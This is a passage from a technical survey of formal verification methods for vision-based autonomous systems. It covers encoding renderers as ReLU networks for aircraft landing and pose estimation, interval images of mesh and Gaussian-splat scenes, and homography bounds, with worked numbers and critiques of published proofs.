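A camera adds perspective, which the scanner lacks. *NNLander-VeriF* (Santa Cruz and Shoukry, 2022) verifies a network that lands an aircraft from black-and-white pictures of 16 by 16 pixels. The scene contains only the two long edges of a runway, 40 m apart and 3,000 m long. One network serves as both p and c, turning each picture directly into a command that changes the aircraft's pitch (the angle of its nose). The goal is to write g as a ReLU network too, so that an existing verifier can analyse the two networks as one.

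An ideal pinhole camera draws a point X metres to the right and Z metres ahead at column m·X/Z + 8, where m depends on the focal length and the pixel size, and 8 is the middle of the picture. If m is 160, the near left corner of the runway, 20 m to the left (X = −20), appears at column 6 from 1,600 m away, column 4 from 800 m and column 0 from 400 m. A ReLU network computes a function made of finitely many linear pieces, so it cannot reproduce the division by Z exactly.

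Santa Cruz and Shoukry avoid the division by describing the aircraft with new coordinates, which record where the runway appears in the picture instead of the aircraft's distance and height. For one runway edge, the new coordinates are the column and row of the near end, P = (P₁, P₂), the column and row of the far end, Q = (Q₁, Q₂), and a fifth number, k = P₁Q₂ − P₂Q₁. The network that draws the picture takes these five numbers as input, so the division has already been done.

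The division is still part of the closed loop, but it moves into the dynamics F, which now have to convert the image coordinates to metres, move the aircraft, and convert the result back to image coordinates. This is worthwhile because the method evaluates F only at individual points and adds a safety margin, while the network verifier has to cover whole regions.

### One pixel edge, with numbers

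A pixel should be white if the runway edge passes through it, which the method tests by checking whether the line from P to Q crosses any of the pixel's four sides. For a side from A to B, it computes four numbers:

O₁ = P₁(A₂ − B₂) + P₂(B₁ − A₁) + A₁B₂ − A₂B₁,

O₂ = the same with Q in place of P,

O₃ = −P₁A₂ + P₂A₁ + Q₁A₂ − Q₂A₁ + k,

O₄ = the same with B in place of A.

The signs of O₁ and O₂ show which side of the line through A and B each runway end is on, and the signs of O₃ and O₄ show which side of the runway line A and B are on. The lines cross if the signs differ within each pair. A and B are fixed for each pixel, so all four numbers are weighted sums of the five inputs plus a constant. Without the fifth input, k, O₃ and O₄ would contain products of two inputs, which a ReLU network can't compute exactly.

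Two numbers v and w have the same sign exactly when |v + w| − |v| − |w| = 0. If the signs differ, the result is negative. Take a runway edge from P = (4, 2) to Q = (6, 12), so that k = 4·12 − 2·6 = 36, and test two neighbouring pixel sides:

| Pixel side | O₁, O₂ | Sign test | O₃, O₄ | Sign test | Crossed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 6) to (5, 6) | −4, 6 | 2 − 4 − 6 = −8 | 8, −2 | 6 − 8 − 2 = −4 | Yes |
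| (5, 6) to (6, 6) | −4, 6 | 2 − 4 − 6 = −8 | −2, −12 | 14 − 2 − 12 = 0 | No |

This is correct, since the runway edge reaches row 6 at column 4.8.

Each absolute value takes two ReLUs, because |v| = max(v, 0) + max(−v, 0). The network takes the minimum of the four results to check whether the line crosses at least one of the four sides, using min(v, w) = (v + w)/2 − |v − w|/2. The total is 68 units per pixel for each runway edge, or 17,408 for the whole picture, and twice that for both edges.

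Two details make the result inexact. A line short enough to fit inside one pixel crosses none of its sides, so the test misses it. The last step also has to turn a negative number into a white pixel and zero into a black one, and sums and ReLUs can't produce that jump because they only build continuous functions. A steep ramp comes close, and a solver that allows yes/no variables can represent the jump exactly. Santa Cruz and Shoukry state that their network draws the same pictures as the pinhole camera, but the identities above don't produce the jump.

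### From regions to a claim about the landing

To analyse the closed loop, Santa Cruz and Shoukry divide the image coordinates into 4,096 cubes, 16 along each of three axes. Three coordinates are enough because the simplified aircraft flies straight towards the runway at a constant 25 m/s, so only its height, distance and pitch vary. For each cube, they compute where the aircraft would be after one step of 0.1 seconds if it started at the centre, and add a margin around that point. One part of the margin allows for starts elsewhere in the cube. The other allows for the different commands the network might give there, and depends on μ, the largest difference between the command at the centre and the command anywhere else in the cube.

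Computing μ is hard, so the method assumes a value, builds the graph of possible moves between cubes, and checks whether the graph meets the requirement. It then raises μ to find how much variation the requirement allows, which here was 1.1 radians per second. Building and checking the graph took 2,000 seconds for the smallest value of μ and 7,000 for the largest. A verifier must then prove one ordinary network property for each cube, that the command stays within 1.1 radians per second of the command at the cube's centre. If this holds for every cube, the closed loop meets the requirement.

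The verifier took 76 seconds per cube on average. The published timings cover 100 random cubes and the first 500. Santa Cruz and Shoukry report that the network met the requirement, which depends on all 4,096 cubes. Checking them one after another at the measured rate would take about 86 hours.

The requirement is very narrow. The aircraft must never be simultaneously 800 m along the runway axis, 200 m up and pitched at 1 radian (57°). An aircraft that hits the ground before the runway would satisfy this requirement. The check also covers only 20 steps, or two seconds of flight, while the paper's example landing lasts 1,000 steps. The paper mentions two better requirements, touching down with level pitch and landing before the runway ends, but doesn't test either. Proving that the aircraft avoids a larger unsafe zone would be hard at this resolution, because by the published formulas the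 margin is more than five pixels in every direction on a grid only 16 pixels wide.

Santa Cruz and Shoukry acknowledge that realistic image formation may not be piecewise linear, that the model can't include image noise, and that the computation grows with the number of pixels. They leave wind and curved shapes to later work.

### Signs and markings as polygons

*Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry, 2026) extends the renderer from two lines to any flat object made of polygons. It also verifies perception separately from control, as CAMUS recommends. The scene parameters are the camera's pose (three position coordinates and three angles relative to the object). The perception network p has to recover all six from the picture.

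The geometric generative model renders an image in three stages. It first rotates, shifts and projects each polygon's corners. Then, for every pixel and every polygon, it computes one number per side of the polygon, whose sign shows which side of that line the pixel is on. The pixel is inside if all the signs agree, which happens when the sum of the absolute values equals the absolute value of the sum. For a triangle with the values −3, −5 and −2, both are 10, so the pixel is inside. With −3, −5 and 2, they are 10 and 6, so it is outside. The last stage combines the polygons with "and", "or" and "not", which allows shapes with holes.

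The model has the layout of a neural network, but its weights come from the camera's focal length and the object's dimensions, so it needs no training. It also contains sines and products, which ReLU verifiers can't process exactly. Instead of putting the model into a solver, the method runs it forwards on a grid of poses and uses a bound on its rate of change to cover the poses in between. In terms of the access levels in the first section, the renderer's full operations are available, but the method uses only its outputs and a bound on its derivative.

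This makes much larger pictures practical. At 640 by 480 pixels, the model of a triangular slow-vehicle sign has about 6 million units in its largest layer and draws a picture in 3.5 milliseconds. For runway markings with 19 polygons, the figures are 47 million units and 31 milliseconds.

### The bound on the pose error

The aim is to find a number ε that satisfies the relaxed CAMUS property, ‖s − p(g(s))‖ ≤ ε for all s in S, where the scene s is the camera's pose. The argument is similar to the half-metre test example in the first section. Every pose s has a grid pose s′ at most η away. If the picture changes by at most L_g per unit of movement, and the estimate by at most L_p per unit of change in the picture, then the estimates for s and s′ differ by at most L_g·L_p·η. The estimate for s′ is wrong by at most e, the largest error measured on the grid, and s′ itself is up to η away from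 s. Adding these three bounds gives η(L_g·L_p + 1) + e. The published formula has δ + η in place of η, where δ is the greatest distance between two poses that produce the same picture.

For translation, the grid step was 50 mm and the published value of L_g·L_p for the sign was 0.1651, so the bound is 50 · 1.1651 + 375.4 ≈ 434 mm.

| | Slow-vehicle sign | Runway markings, model 30 cm long |
|---|---|---|
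| Camera distance | 0.35 to 1.5 m | 1.2 to 4 m |
| Grid poses | 1.6 million | 5.8 million |
| Median error | 57 mm, 1.7° | 128 mm, 2.5° |
| Largest error on the grid | 375 mm, 16.0° | 1,963 mm, 24.5° |
| Published bound | 434 mm, 21.8° | 2,033 mm, 31.5° |

The bound for the runway markings is too loose to be useful. A program that always output the middle of the permitted positions, regardless of the image, would be off by at most about 1.64 m.

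The same jump also leaves a gap in the proof. An arbitrarily small movement can switch a pixel from black to white and so change the image by a whole unit. No finite L_g allows for that, yet the calculation uses L_g = 1. The measured errors confirm that the constants are too small. Two of the grid poses face the sign in the same direction, one from 550 mm away and the other from 1,500 mm. If L_g·L_p were really 0.1651, their estimates could differ by at most 0.1651 · 950 ≈ 157 mm. Since the true positions are 950 mm apart, at least one estimate would have to be wrong by 397 mm or more, but the largest error anywhere on the grid is 375 mm.

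The figure of 434 mm is therefore not a proven limit. No test error exceeded it, but the test poses came from the grid, so the tests did not cover the poses in between, where the bound matters. A proof would require a guaranteed limit on how many pixels can switch between neighbouring grid poses. Methods that bound whole images, developed for fuller renderers, could provide that limit.

### Poses that look alike

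As with the obstacles at 20 m and 40 m, look-alike scenes make a tight bound impossible. The slow-vehicle sign is a triangle with its corners cut off, and it looks the same when rotated by 120°. Santa Cruz and colleagues therefore narrow S by limiting the camera's tilt and turn to ranges that exclude the look-alike poses.

They then compare the pictures from the remaining poses, find that no two poses on the grid produce the same one, and set δ to zero. The grid can't support that conclusion, because its poses are 50 mm and 5° apart, while poses that differ by a fraction of a pixel share a picture, as the paper explains. The mistake is harmless here because the three-step argument above doesn't need δ. If two distant grid poses shared a picture, the estimate would be badly wrong for at least one of them, and e would already include that error.

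Symmetry also explains why the authors train a network instead of using direct geometric formulas. They compared the network with five standard methods that compute the pose from matched points. On the sign, the four better methods typically found the position to within 4 to 11 mm, against 57 mm for the network. But they gave a usable answer for only 70% to 86% of the pictures, and their worst rotation errors were between 66° and 82°, because they sometimes picked the wrong corner of the triangle. The network produced an answer for every picture, and its rotation error never exceeded 12° in this test. Its training covered only one of the symmetric orientations, so it avoids the ambiguity between them.

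### Noise, clutter and a real camera

Real pictures contain wrong pixels. If at most n pixels are wrong, the bound grows by L_p·√n, so four times as many wrong pixels add twice as much error. The wrong pixels can be anywhere, even clustered along the sign's edge. This matters because sensor faults often occur in patterns. A large object in front of the sign or a change in the overall lighting would alter more pixels than any reasonable n allows, so the guarantee wouldn't apply.

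To handle objects other than the target, the method divides the poses into regions and gives each region a mask, the set of all pixels that the target could light up from any pose in it. It removes everything outside each mask from the picture and estimates a pose from what is left. To confirm that the target is there, it redraws the target from poses near the estimate and looks for a match. This works if the other objects stay outside the correct mask or cover few enough pixels inside it to count as noise. The proof that the detector never misses a target also relies on a finite L_g. According to the proof, neighbouring grid poses differ by less than one pixel and so produce identical pictures, but then every pose on the grid would produce the same picture.

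For the tests with real pictures, Santa Cruz and colleagues used an event camera, whose pixels record changes in brightness instead of absolute brightness. This suits a black-and-white model because the changes occur mostly at edges. The sign's corners in the model's pictures were at most about 3 pixels from those in the camera's pictures at full resolution.

In the clutter experiment, the camera recorded 1,320 frames of the runway markings, which the method processed with 27 masks. The paper shows twelve of the frames, all with errors within the certified bounds. However, the permitted positions covered only 20 by 20 cm, so any answer inside that area would have been within 29 cm of the truth. Each picture also averages ten 100-millisecond frames, and a moving vehicle would change its pose during that time. The evidence for speed is more convincing, since the network processed all 27 masked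 pictures in about 4 milliseconds.

### Enclosing the poses behind one picture

*Perception with Guarantees* (Ladner, Shoukry and Althoff, 2026) presents a related method that doesn't depend on a trained estimator being correct. From one image, it computes a set of poses that is certain to contain the true one.

Most of the computation happens in advance. The method divides the possible poses into boxes and applies the pinhole formulas to each box, using sets instead of numbers. It replaces curved functions with straight lines plus an error. Between 30° and 90°, for example, sin x is always within 0.0602 of 0.4851x + 0.2981 (with x in radians). The sets record how each projected corner depends on the pose, just as the linear bounds in the first section kept the relation between r and y. Each box yields a picture in which a pixel is white if any pose in the box could make it white.

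When a real picture arrives, the method discards every box whose precomputed picture can't account for the white pixels. For each remaining box, there is a small area of the picture where a given corner of the target could appear. The corner has to be in one of the white pixels there, which gives linear inequalities on the pose. The inequalities from each corner cut away more of the box, and the answer is whatever remains of all the boxes. The method can handle the pixel jump because it encloses all possible pictures and needs no limit on their rate of change.

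The tests used 100 simulated landing pictures for each of three runway markings and 138 event-camera pictures of the slow-vehicle sign. The computed set always contained the true pose. For the sign, it took up 5.5% of the volume of permitted poses on average, or 1.2% after a simple filter removed noise. Because poses have six dimensions, a set with 1.2% of the volume can still extend over 48% of the range in each dimension, which would be almost half a metre for the distance to the sign.

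The guarantee holds only if the target is clearly visible and is the only object in the picture. Noise may add white pixels but must not erase the target's edges, an assumption Ladner and colleagues justify by the way event cameras work. They set the noise limit at 1% of all pixels by examining their recordings, so a noisier picture could break the guarantee. The proof also does not cover the filter, so the tighter result holds only if the filter leaves the edges intact.

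The two methods suit different proofs. A bound on a trained estimator holds for every pose in S and is available before the system runs, so an engineer can use it in a controller proof like the braking calculation with the 5 m tolerance. An enclosure applies to only one picture. It is small when the picture is informative and large when many poses look alike, but its size isn't known in advance, so the controller has to find an action that is safe for every pose in the set. It is also slower, taking two to three seconds per picture in the current MATLAB program, and an aircraft at 25 m/s covers more than 50 m in that time.

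### Scenes that suit exact encoding

Exact encoding makes sense when the geometry is already specified. Runway markings and traffic signs follow published standards, so their dimensions are known and the polygons fit in a short file. They are also flat and high in contrast, so a black-and-white image is a reasonable model of them. Lidar in a building with straight walls is a similar case.

The number of free scene parameters matters more than the number of polygons. Going from the sign to the runway markings multiplied the number of corners by eight and the drawing time by nine. But halving the grid step in all six pose coordinates multiplies the number of pictures by 64. At the measured speed, the existing runway grid takes about two days to draw, so the finer grid would take about four months on the same machine.

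For the braking car, exact encoding would work if the obstacle were a flat white board of known size on a plain background. The proof would cover every distance to that board, but not the shading, textures and weather that CARLA renders. A pedestrian has no standard size or fixed outline, so nobody can list the polygons in advance.

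## Bound what a full renderer can produce

A runway marking fits in a short list of corners, but a street scene can have tens of thousands of edges. For such scenes, verifiers give up on the exact picture and compute an interval image, in which each pixel holds a lower and an upper limit instead of one value. The task is to find two numbers lᵢ and uᵢ for every pixel i such that

lᵢ ≤ g(s)ᵢ ≤ uᵢ  for all s in S.

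Here S is a set of camera poses, sometimes combined with changes to the scene. A network verifier can then take the interval image as its input set and bound the output of p. The pixel bounds have to be tight enough to prove something as well as sound, because letting every pixel range from black to white is always sound.

Counting the pixels whose two limits differ would also supply the limit on picture changes that the pose-error proof in the previous section lacks.

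Three methods compute such limits. One starts from triangle meshes, another starts from scenes reconstructed from photographs, and the third needs only a single photograph of a flat surface.

### Regions where the picture stays the same

Many simulators store a scene as a mesh, a list of coloured triangles. *Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems*, by Habeeb, Deka and colleagues, presents AirVerif, a verification tool that relies on a digital picture changing in jumps as the camera moves. AirVerif's renderer finds the pixel that contains each corner of a triangle, and those pixels determine which others the triangle fills. If the camera moves so little that every corner stays in its pixel and no triangle moves in front of another, the picture does not change.

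These regions of identical pictures have a convenient shape if the camera never rotates. Take the 49-pixel-wide camera from the group's tests, and a corner that is X metres to the right and Z metres ahead. The corner appears 68.4·X/Z columns from the middle of the picture, so it stays in column a as long as

a·Z ≤ 68.4·X < (a + 1)·Z.

Both inequalities are linear in the camera's position, so a solver can handle them directly.

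The difficulty is the number of regions. A corner 10 m ahead moves to the next pixel column each time the camera moves about 15 cm sideways. With 1,000 corners at that distance, the camera crosses a boundary about every 0.15 mm, and moving up or forward adds more boundaries. AirVerif's basic algorithm works for scenes of around 100 triangles. On a scene with 5,187 edges, it ran for more than nine hours and produced only 22 regions.

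### Interval images of a mesh

In *Interval Image Abstraction for Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems*, Habeeb, D'Souza and colleagues describe the same group's next tool, CamVerif. It avoids this explosion by handling one triangle at a time, because a single triangle produces few distinct images when the camera stays within a small region. For each pixel, CamVerif records the range of colours the triangle can give that pixel and the range of distances between the camera and the part of the triangle seen there. If the triangle misses the pixel from some camera positions, the colour range includes the background colour and the distance range includes infinity.

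The tool then merges the triangles by depth. For each pixel, it finds the smallest upper limit on distance among the triangles. Any triangle whose lower limit is greater than that is certainly hidden, so the tool drops it. The pixel's colour range covers the colours of all the remaining triangles.

Suppose a red triangle stands in front of a green one, against a white background. At one pixel, the red triangle is 10 to 10.5 m away from every camera position, and the green one is at least 20 m away. The smallest upper limit is 10.5 m and the green triangle is always farther than that, so the pixel is exactly red. At a pixel near the edge, the red triangle doesn't cover the pixel from some positions, so its distance ranges from 10 m to infinity. The same is true of the green triangle, so its upper limit is also infinite. Neither triangle rules out the other, and the pixel may be red, green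 or white. Separate ranges for the red, green and blue channels can't represent only these three colours, because each channel has to run from 0 to 255, which also allows black, blue and every other colour.

Habeeb and colleagues prove that the resulting interval image contains every picture the camera can take from the region. Their scenes are simpler than a driving simulator's, with coloured triangles but no lights, shadows or reflections. The published algorithm also takes each triangle's colour from one corner, so the proof holds only if all three corners have the same colour.

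### A drone among buildings

CamVerif applies this to a whole closed loop. A drone follows a road, and its network outputs "left", "straight" or "right" for each picture. The controller turns that output into a velocity, and after a fixed time the camera takes the next picture. CamVerif starts with a small box of positions, computes its interval image, and uses α,β-CROWN to determine which directions the network could output. It then moves the box in each possible direction and repeats, which produces a tree of boxes.

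A box that touches an obstacle might be a false alarm, so CamVerif traces the colliding part of the box back to the last branching point, cuts it into smaller cubes and computes their interval images. It discards the cubes from which the network's output would never put the vehicle on the colliding path. If a few rounds of this don't show whether the collision is real, CamVerif uses AirVerif's exact regions. This fallback makes the procedure complete as well as sound, because the vehicle must move forward at every step and so reaches the target after a limited number of steps.

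CamVerif settled all 28 of the main test runs, proving 21 safe and finding a collision in seven. AirVerif settled 15. The table shows some of the runs that CamVerif proved safe.

| Scene | Edges | Distance to target | Interval images | Directions ruled out | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest test scene | 36 | 10.5 m | 12 | 24 of 36 | 3 min |
| Buildings | 5,187 | 6.5 m | 12 | 23 of 36 | 48 min |
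| Pine trees | 11,091 | 6.5 m | 9 | 18 of 27 | 64 min |
| Largest warehouse (floor robot) | 50,376 | 10.5 m | 218 | 81 of 654 | 36 h |
| London streets | 68,400 | 10.5 m | 403 | 0 of 1,209 | 82 h |

In the pine-tree scene, every interval image left just one possible direction, so the analysis followed a single path. In the London scene, the interval images did not rule out any direction, so CamVerif explored every sequence of directions and found that none hits anything within 10.5 m. That proof would hold for any network, so it is not evidence of this network's quality.

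Distant targets are also a problem. With the target 25.5 m away, none of CamVerif's five runs had finished after 20 hours. For the Buildings scene, the analysis used starting regions of only one cubic centimetre, so covering a cubic metre would take a million of them. Small regions can still matter. In one simple scene, CamVerif proved the usual starting region safe but found a collision from a starting cube only 3 cm wide.

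### Scenes made of blurred blobs

A mesh has to be modelled by hand or converted from map data, whereas a Gaussian splat scene is built from photographs. The splat scene consists of many blurred, partly transparent blobs, each with a centre, a colour, an opacity and a covariance matrix, which records the blob's size, shape and orientation. A training program adjusts these numbers until the rendered scene matches the photographs.

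Li, Ji and colleagues (2025) bound the pictures of such scenes in *Abstract Rendering*, with a program called AbstractSplat. It follows the ordinary splat renderer, which computes each pixel in four steps:

1. Convert every blob's centre and shape to the camera's coordinates.
2. Project the blob onto the image, where it becomes a flat ellipse with a 2 × 2 covariance matrix Σ, and record its depth d.
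3. Compute the blob's opacity at this pixel, a = o · exp(−½ qᵀΣ⁻¹q), where o is its overall opacity and q points from the ellipse's centre to the pixel.
4. Sort the blobs by depth and blend their colours. Each blob adds its colour times a, times the share of light that the blobs in front of it let through.

The first two steps consist of additions, multiplications and divisions by the depth, and ordinary linear bound propagation handles them well. The inverse Σ⁻¹ and the sorting need special treatment.

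### An inverse without division

The textbook formula for inverting a 2 × 2 matrix divides by its determinant, the product of the diagonal entries minus the product of the other two. For a long, thin blob, that difference is close to zero, so small uncertainties in the entries become large ones in the inverse. Li and colleagues give an example in which every entry of Σ is known to within about 1%, yet the first entry of the inverse ranges from 37.9 to 51.9.

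AbstractSplat replaces the division with a Taylor series, a sum of powers. It is easiest to follow for a single number. To bound 1/x for x between 0.8 and 1.2, let e = 1 − x, which lies between −0.2 and 0.2. Then

1/x = 1 + e + e² + e³ + …

Stopping after e² leaves an error of at most 0.2³/(1 − 0.2) = 0.01, and stopping after e⁸ reduces it to less than a millionth. The sum uses only additions and multiplications, so linear bounds can track how each term depends on the camera pose.

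The matrix version starts from the matrix X₀ in the middle of the range, whose inverse the program can compute exactly:

X⁻¹ = X₀⁻¹(I + E + E² + …),  E = (X₀ − X)X₀⁻¹.

AbstractSplat stops the series at the eighth power by default and widens the result by a guaranteed bound on the remainder. The series converges only if the size of E is less than 1, so the program splits the input range until this holds. In a worked example, the textbook formula gives bounds on the inverse with a total width of 1.22. The series reduces this to 0.70, compared with an observed width of 0.66.

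### Occlusion without sorting

Sorting causes a different kind of error. Suppose two white blobs have opacities of 0.8 and 0.5 at a pixel, and their depths are x and x + 1, where x can be anywhere between −1 and 1. The 0.8 blob is always in front, so the pixel's brightness is always 0.8 + 0.2 · 0.5 = 0.9.

A verifier that bounds each blob's depth separately gets the ranges −1 to 1 and 0 to 2. These overlap, so it can't determine which blob comes first. Each place in the sorted list could hold an opacity between 0.5 and 0.8, and the bounds allow the same blob to fill both places. The resulting brightness range is 0.6 to 1.2, which extends past pure white at 1.

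AbstractSplat skips the sorting and compares the blobs in pairs:

colour = Σᵢ cᵢ aᵢ Πⱼ (1 − aⱼ · [dᵢ > dⱼ]),

where cᵢ is the colour of blob i, and the bracket is 1 if blob i is behind blob j and 0 otherwise. For ordinary inputs, this gives the same colour as sorting. For ranges of inputs it gives tighter bounds, because the comparison uses the difference between two depths. In the example, that difference is always 1. The unknown x cancels, just as s did in the two-pixel camera, and the bound is exactly 0.9.

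Li and colleagues also test a scene with a red, a green and a blue blob and a camera whose coordinates can each vary by 0.3. At one pixel, the upper limit for red is 0.6526 with sorting and 0.575 with pairwise comparison. The highest red value in the sampled pictures is 0.574. The true maximum can't be below a sampled value or above either limit, so it lies between 0.574 and 0.575.

The drawback is that a scene with 100,000 blobs has 10 billion pairs, so the program divides the picture into tiles and processes the blobs in batches. For one street scene, enlarging the tiles from 4 × 4 to 8 × 8 pixels cut the running time from 283 to 110 seconds but raised memory use from about 2 to 15 gigabytes.

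### How wide the limits are

Li and colleagues measure tightness by each pixel's gap, the distance between its lowest and highest colour. With three channels each ranging from 0 to 1, the largest gap is √3, or about 1.73. A pixel with that gap could be any colour, so the interval image gives no information about it.

In the table, "parts" is the number of pieces the program divided the set of poses into. The sampled gaps come from randomly chosen poses, so the true gap lies between the sampled gap and the computed one.

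| Scene | Blobs | Camera movement | Parts | Time | Mean gap, computed (sampled) | Largest gap, computed (sampled) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy bulldozer | 56,989 | 0.1 rad turn (5.7°) | 10 | 22 min | 0.51 (0.22) | 1.73 (1.57) |
| Pine trees | 113,368 | 10 m, one axis | 100 | 48 min | 0.47 (0.18) | 1.73 (1.37) |
| Pine trees | 113,368 | 10 m, one axis | 200 | 82 min | 0.41 (0.18) | 1.73 (1.37) |
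| Garden | 524,407 | 5 cm, one axis | 1 | 5 min | 1.10 (0.08) | 1.73 (0.83) |
| Tree stump | 751,333 | 2 mm, all axes | 1 | 10 min | 0.12 (0.01) | 1.53 (0.41) |
| Airport | 878,217 | 0.001 rad turn (0.06°) | 1 | 20 min | 0.40 (0.02) | 1.64 (0.62) |

The method can handle large scenes, but the bounds are often loose. In 10 of the 13 published cases of this kind, the largest gap is 1.73, which means at least one pixel is completely undetermined. A proof may still succeed with a few such pixels, since the network may give the same answer whatever their values. The garden case is worse, with a mean gap of 1.10 for a movement of 5 cm. The bounds then give little information about most of the picture, even though pictures sampled over that movement hardly differ.

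Li and colleagues attribute most of the looseness to the many multiplications in the blending formula. Thin blobs also loosen the bounds because their covariance matrices are hard to invert. Retraining the bulldozer scene with a penalty on thin blobs made the bounds visibly tighter. An engineer can therefore make a scene easier to verify, though the proof then applies to the retrained scene.

The scene can vary as well as the camera pose. In the pine-tree scene, AbstractSplat also bounded the pictures when two trees changed colour, moved by up to 1 m or became more transparent. The sun's angle is harder to vary because the light from the original photographs is already part of each blob's colour.

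### Splitting the set of poses

Splitting works because every operation in the rewritten renderer has linear bounds that become as tight as desired on small enough input sets. In the pine-tree rows, going from 100 to 200 parts reduced the mean gap from 0.47 to 0.41. Sampled pictures account for 0.18 of each gap, so the possible excess fell from 0.29 to 0.23, about a fifth, while the running time rose by 71%. For the bulldozer, halving the width of the parts coincided with a drop in the excess from 0.29 to 0.17, although the wider of the two turns needed 60 parts and 138 minutes.

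The bounds are tighter for a verifier than these figures suggest. Li and colleagues compute an interval image for each part, then report one image that covers them all. A verifier can check each part's image separately, so it never has to use the combined range.

The comparison with interval images for meshes also depends on how much splitting each method needs. Li and colleagues trained splat scenes on pictures of two of the mesh scenes and ran both methods at 49 × 49 pixels.

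| Scene and camera movement | AbstractSplat: time, mean gap | Mesh method: time, mean gap |
|---|---|---|
| Pine trees, 1 cm | 125 s, 0.07 | 222 s, 0.05 |
| Pine trees, 2 cm | 124 s, 0.24 | 251 s, 0.05 |
| London streets, 1 cm | 105 s, 0.11 | 26 min, 0.11 |
| London streets, 3 cm | 111 s, 0.32 | 29 min, 0.14 |

AbstractSplat is faster, especially in the larger scene, but its bounds widen much more quickly as the movement grows. In the London scene, it could split a 3 cm movement into ten parts and still finish sooner than the mesh method. In the pine-tree scene, it is only twice as fast, so it could use far fewer parts before becoming the slower method. These figures are for movement in all three directions, where halving the width of the parts in each direction produces eight times as many parts. Only AbstractSplat can handle a camera that turns.

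### From the picture to the network's answer

In a follow-up paper, also titled *Abstract Rendering*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2025) pass the interval images to perception networks for classification, pose estimation and object detection. They also extend the method to neural radiance fields, in which a neural network gives the colour and density of every point in a scene. The renderer samples points along each pixel's line of sight and blends their colours.

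The order of those points never changes, so there is no sorting problem and the blending can be simpler. Working from back to front, the program repeats one update,

colour ← a·c + (1 − a)·colour,

which uses each opacity only once per update. In an example with five points whose opacities are uncertain by 0.1, the standard formula bounds the brightness between 0.780 and 1.029. The update gives 0.826 to 0.926, and sampling gives 0.831 to 0.922. The same trick works for splat scenes if the camera moves without turning, because the blobs then keep their order in depth.

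For the classifier, a camera circles an airplane, a car or a truck. The program certifies a part of the circle if the lower limit of the correct class's score exceeds the upper limit of every other class's score. For the pose estimator, the error must stay within 20%. For the detector, at least one box must stay above a confidence threshold, which is a weak condition because the box doesn't have to be in the right place. The table gives the share of parts certified, with the share that passed sampling in brackets.

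| Task | Splat scene | Neural radiance field |
|---|---|---|
| Classify the airplane | 74.5% (96.0%) | 22.8% (25.6%) |
| Classify the car | 76.7% (96.3%) | 42.1% (75.9%) |
| Classify the truck | 31.9% (71.8%) | not reported |
| Estimate pose, airplane | 23.3% (52.4%) | 37.2% (46.7%) |
| Estimate pose, truck | 22.2% (37.6%) | 70.0% (75.1%) |
| Detect the airplane | 51.4% (81.5%) | 80.4% (92.2%) |
| Detect the truck | 42.4% (47.2%) | 71.0% (100%) |

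The two columns use different camera distances, so comparing them doesn't show which type of scene is easier to verify. The difference between the two numbers in each cell is the share of parts left undecided. For the airplane in the splat scene, the classifier is certainly right in 74.5% of the parts, another 4% certainly contain an error, and the remaining 21.5% are undecided.

These results needed very fine splitting. In the splat scenes, Ji and colleagues divided the circle into 62,832 parts of about 0.006° each, which is about 4 mm of camera travel at a distance of 40 m. The airplane scene took 19 hours, or about one second per part, with only the angle varying.

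A controller proof has a gap if even one part along the car's path is uncertified, however high the certified share. The braking calculation with the 5 m tolerance, for example, holds only if the estimate is good enough at every distance the car passes through. In their presentation slides, Ji and colleagues describe their pipeline as open loop, meaning that the network's answer doesn't affect the camera's next position, and the paper leaves visual control to future work. CamVerif closes the loop, for meshes. So does the work on compositional geometric transformations mentioned in the first section.

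### Camera motion over a flat surface

For a flat surface, there is a shortcut that needs no 3D scene at all. If a camera photographs a flat sign and then moves, the new picture of the sign is a rearranged copy of the old one. The rule for the rearrangement is called a homography. For a pixel at column u and row v of the new picture, it gives the place in the old picture that shows the same spot on the sign:

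u₀ = (h₁u + h₂v + h₃)/(h₇u + h₈v + h₉),

with a similar formula for the row v₀. The nine numbers follow from the camera's movement, its focal length, and the distance and tilt of the surface.

When the camera only turns sideways by an angle ψ, the column formula becomes

u₀ = m · tan(ψ + arctan(u/m)),

where m is the focal length in pixels and columns count from the middle of the picture. With m = 500 and a turn of 1°, the middle pixel shows what used to be 8.7 columns to its right. A pixel 200 columns from the middle shows what used to be 10.2 columns further out. This stretching towards the edge is the perspective effect that ordinary image rotations and shifts leave out.

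Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) turn this into pixel bounds in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*. The point (u₀, v₀) usually falls between pixels, so the method mixes the values of the four nearest ones. Each new pixel's value therefore follows a continuous curve as the camera moves, though it can rise and fall sharply as the point passes over dark and bright areas. The method needs straight lines that stay below and above this curve.

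To get a lower line, it samples the curve at several camera positions and fits the closest line that stays below all the samples. This line isn't sound yet, because the curve may dip below it between two samples. The next step limits how far it can dip. Suppose that on an interval of 0.1° the line is 0.01 too high at one end and 0.02 too high at the other, and that this error can't change by more than 0.2 per degree. Anywhere in the interval, the error is then at most

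(0.01 + 0.02)/2 + 0.2 · 0.1/2 = 0.025.

If the bound is too far above the largest error found so far, the method splits the interval and tries again. When every interval passes, it lowers the line by the largest error found plus a small tolerance, such as 0.01, so that the line is certain to stay below the curve.

This argument depends on a guaranteed limit on the rate of change, which the polygon renderer in the previous section lacked. Here, mixing neighbouring pixels removes the jumps between black and white, and the formula for u₀ gives the limit. In the tested datasets, it would fail only for turns of 72° or more, far beyond the movements considered here.

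### Fast bounds, fragile networks

Durand and colleagues built on an earlier method by Batten and colleagues that handles only flat image changes such as rotation, so they compared the two methods on rotations. The main improvement was speed. For CIFAR-10 photographs rotated by up to 5°, the time per image fell by 89%, from 910 to 99 seconds. For rotations of up to 20°, it fell by 40%. The area between the lower and upper bounds shrank by about 1% for the small rotations and by up to 7% for the large ones.

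They then tested networks from the VNN-COMP benchmarks on 100 images each of handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and German traffic signs. The table shows the share of images for which the verifier proved that the network's answer stays correct.

| Camera movement | Digits | Photographs | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll, 0 to 5° | 61% | 69% | 0% |
| Pitch, 0 to 5° | 5% | 10% | 0% |
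| Yaw, 0 to 5° | 25% | 7% | 0% |
| Forward, 0 to 1 m | 50% | 21% | 0% |
| Sideways, 0 to 1 m | 73% | 83% | 0% |
| Vertical, 0 to 1 m | 53% | 24% | 0% |

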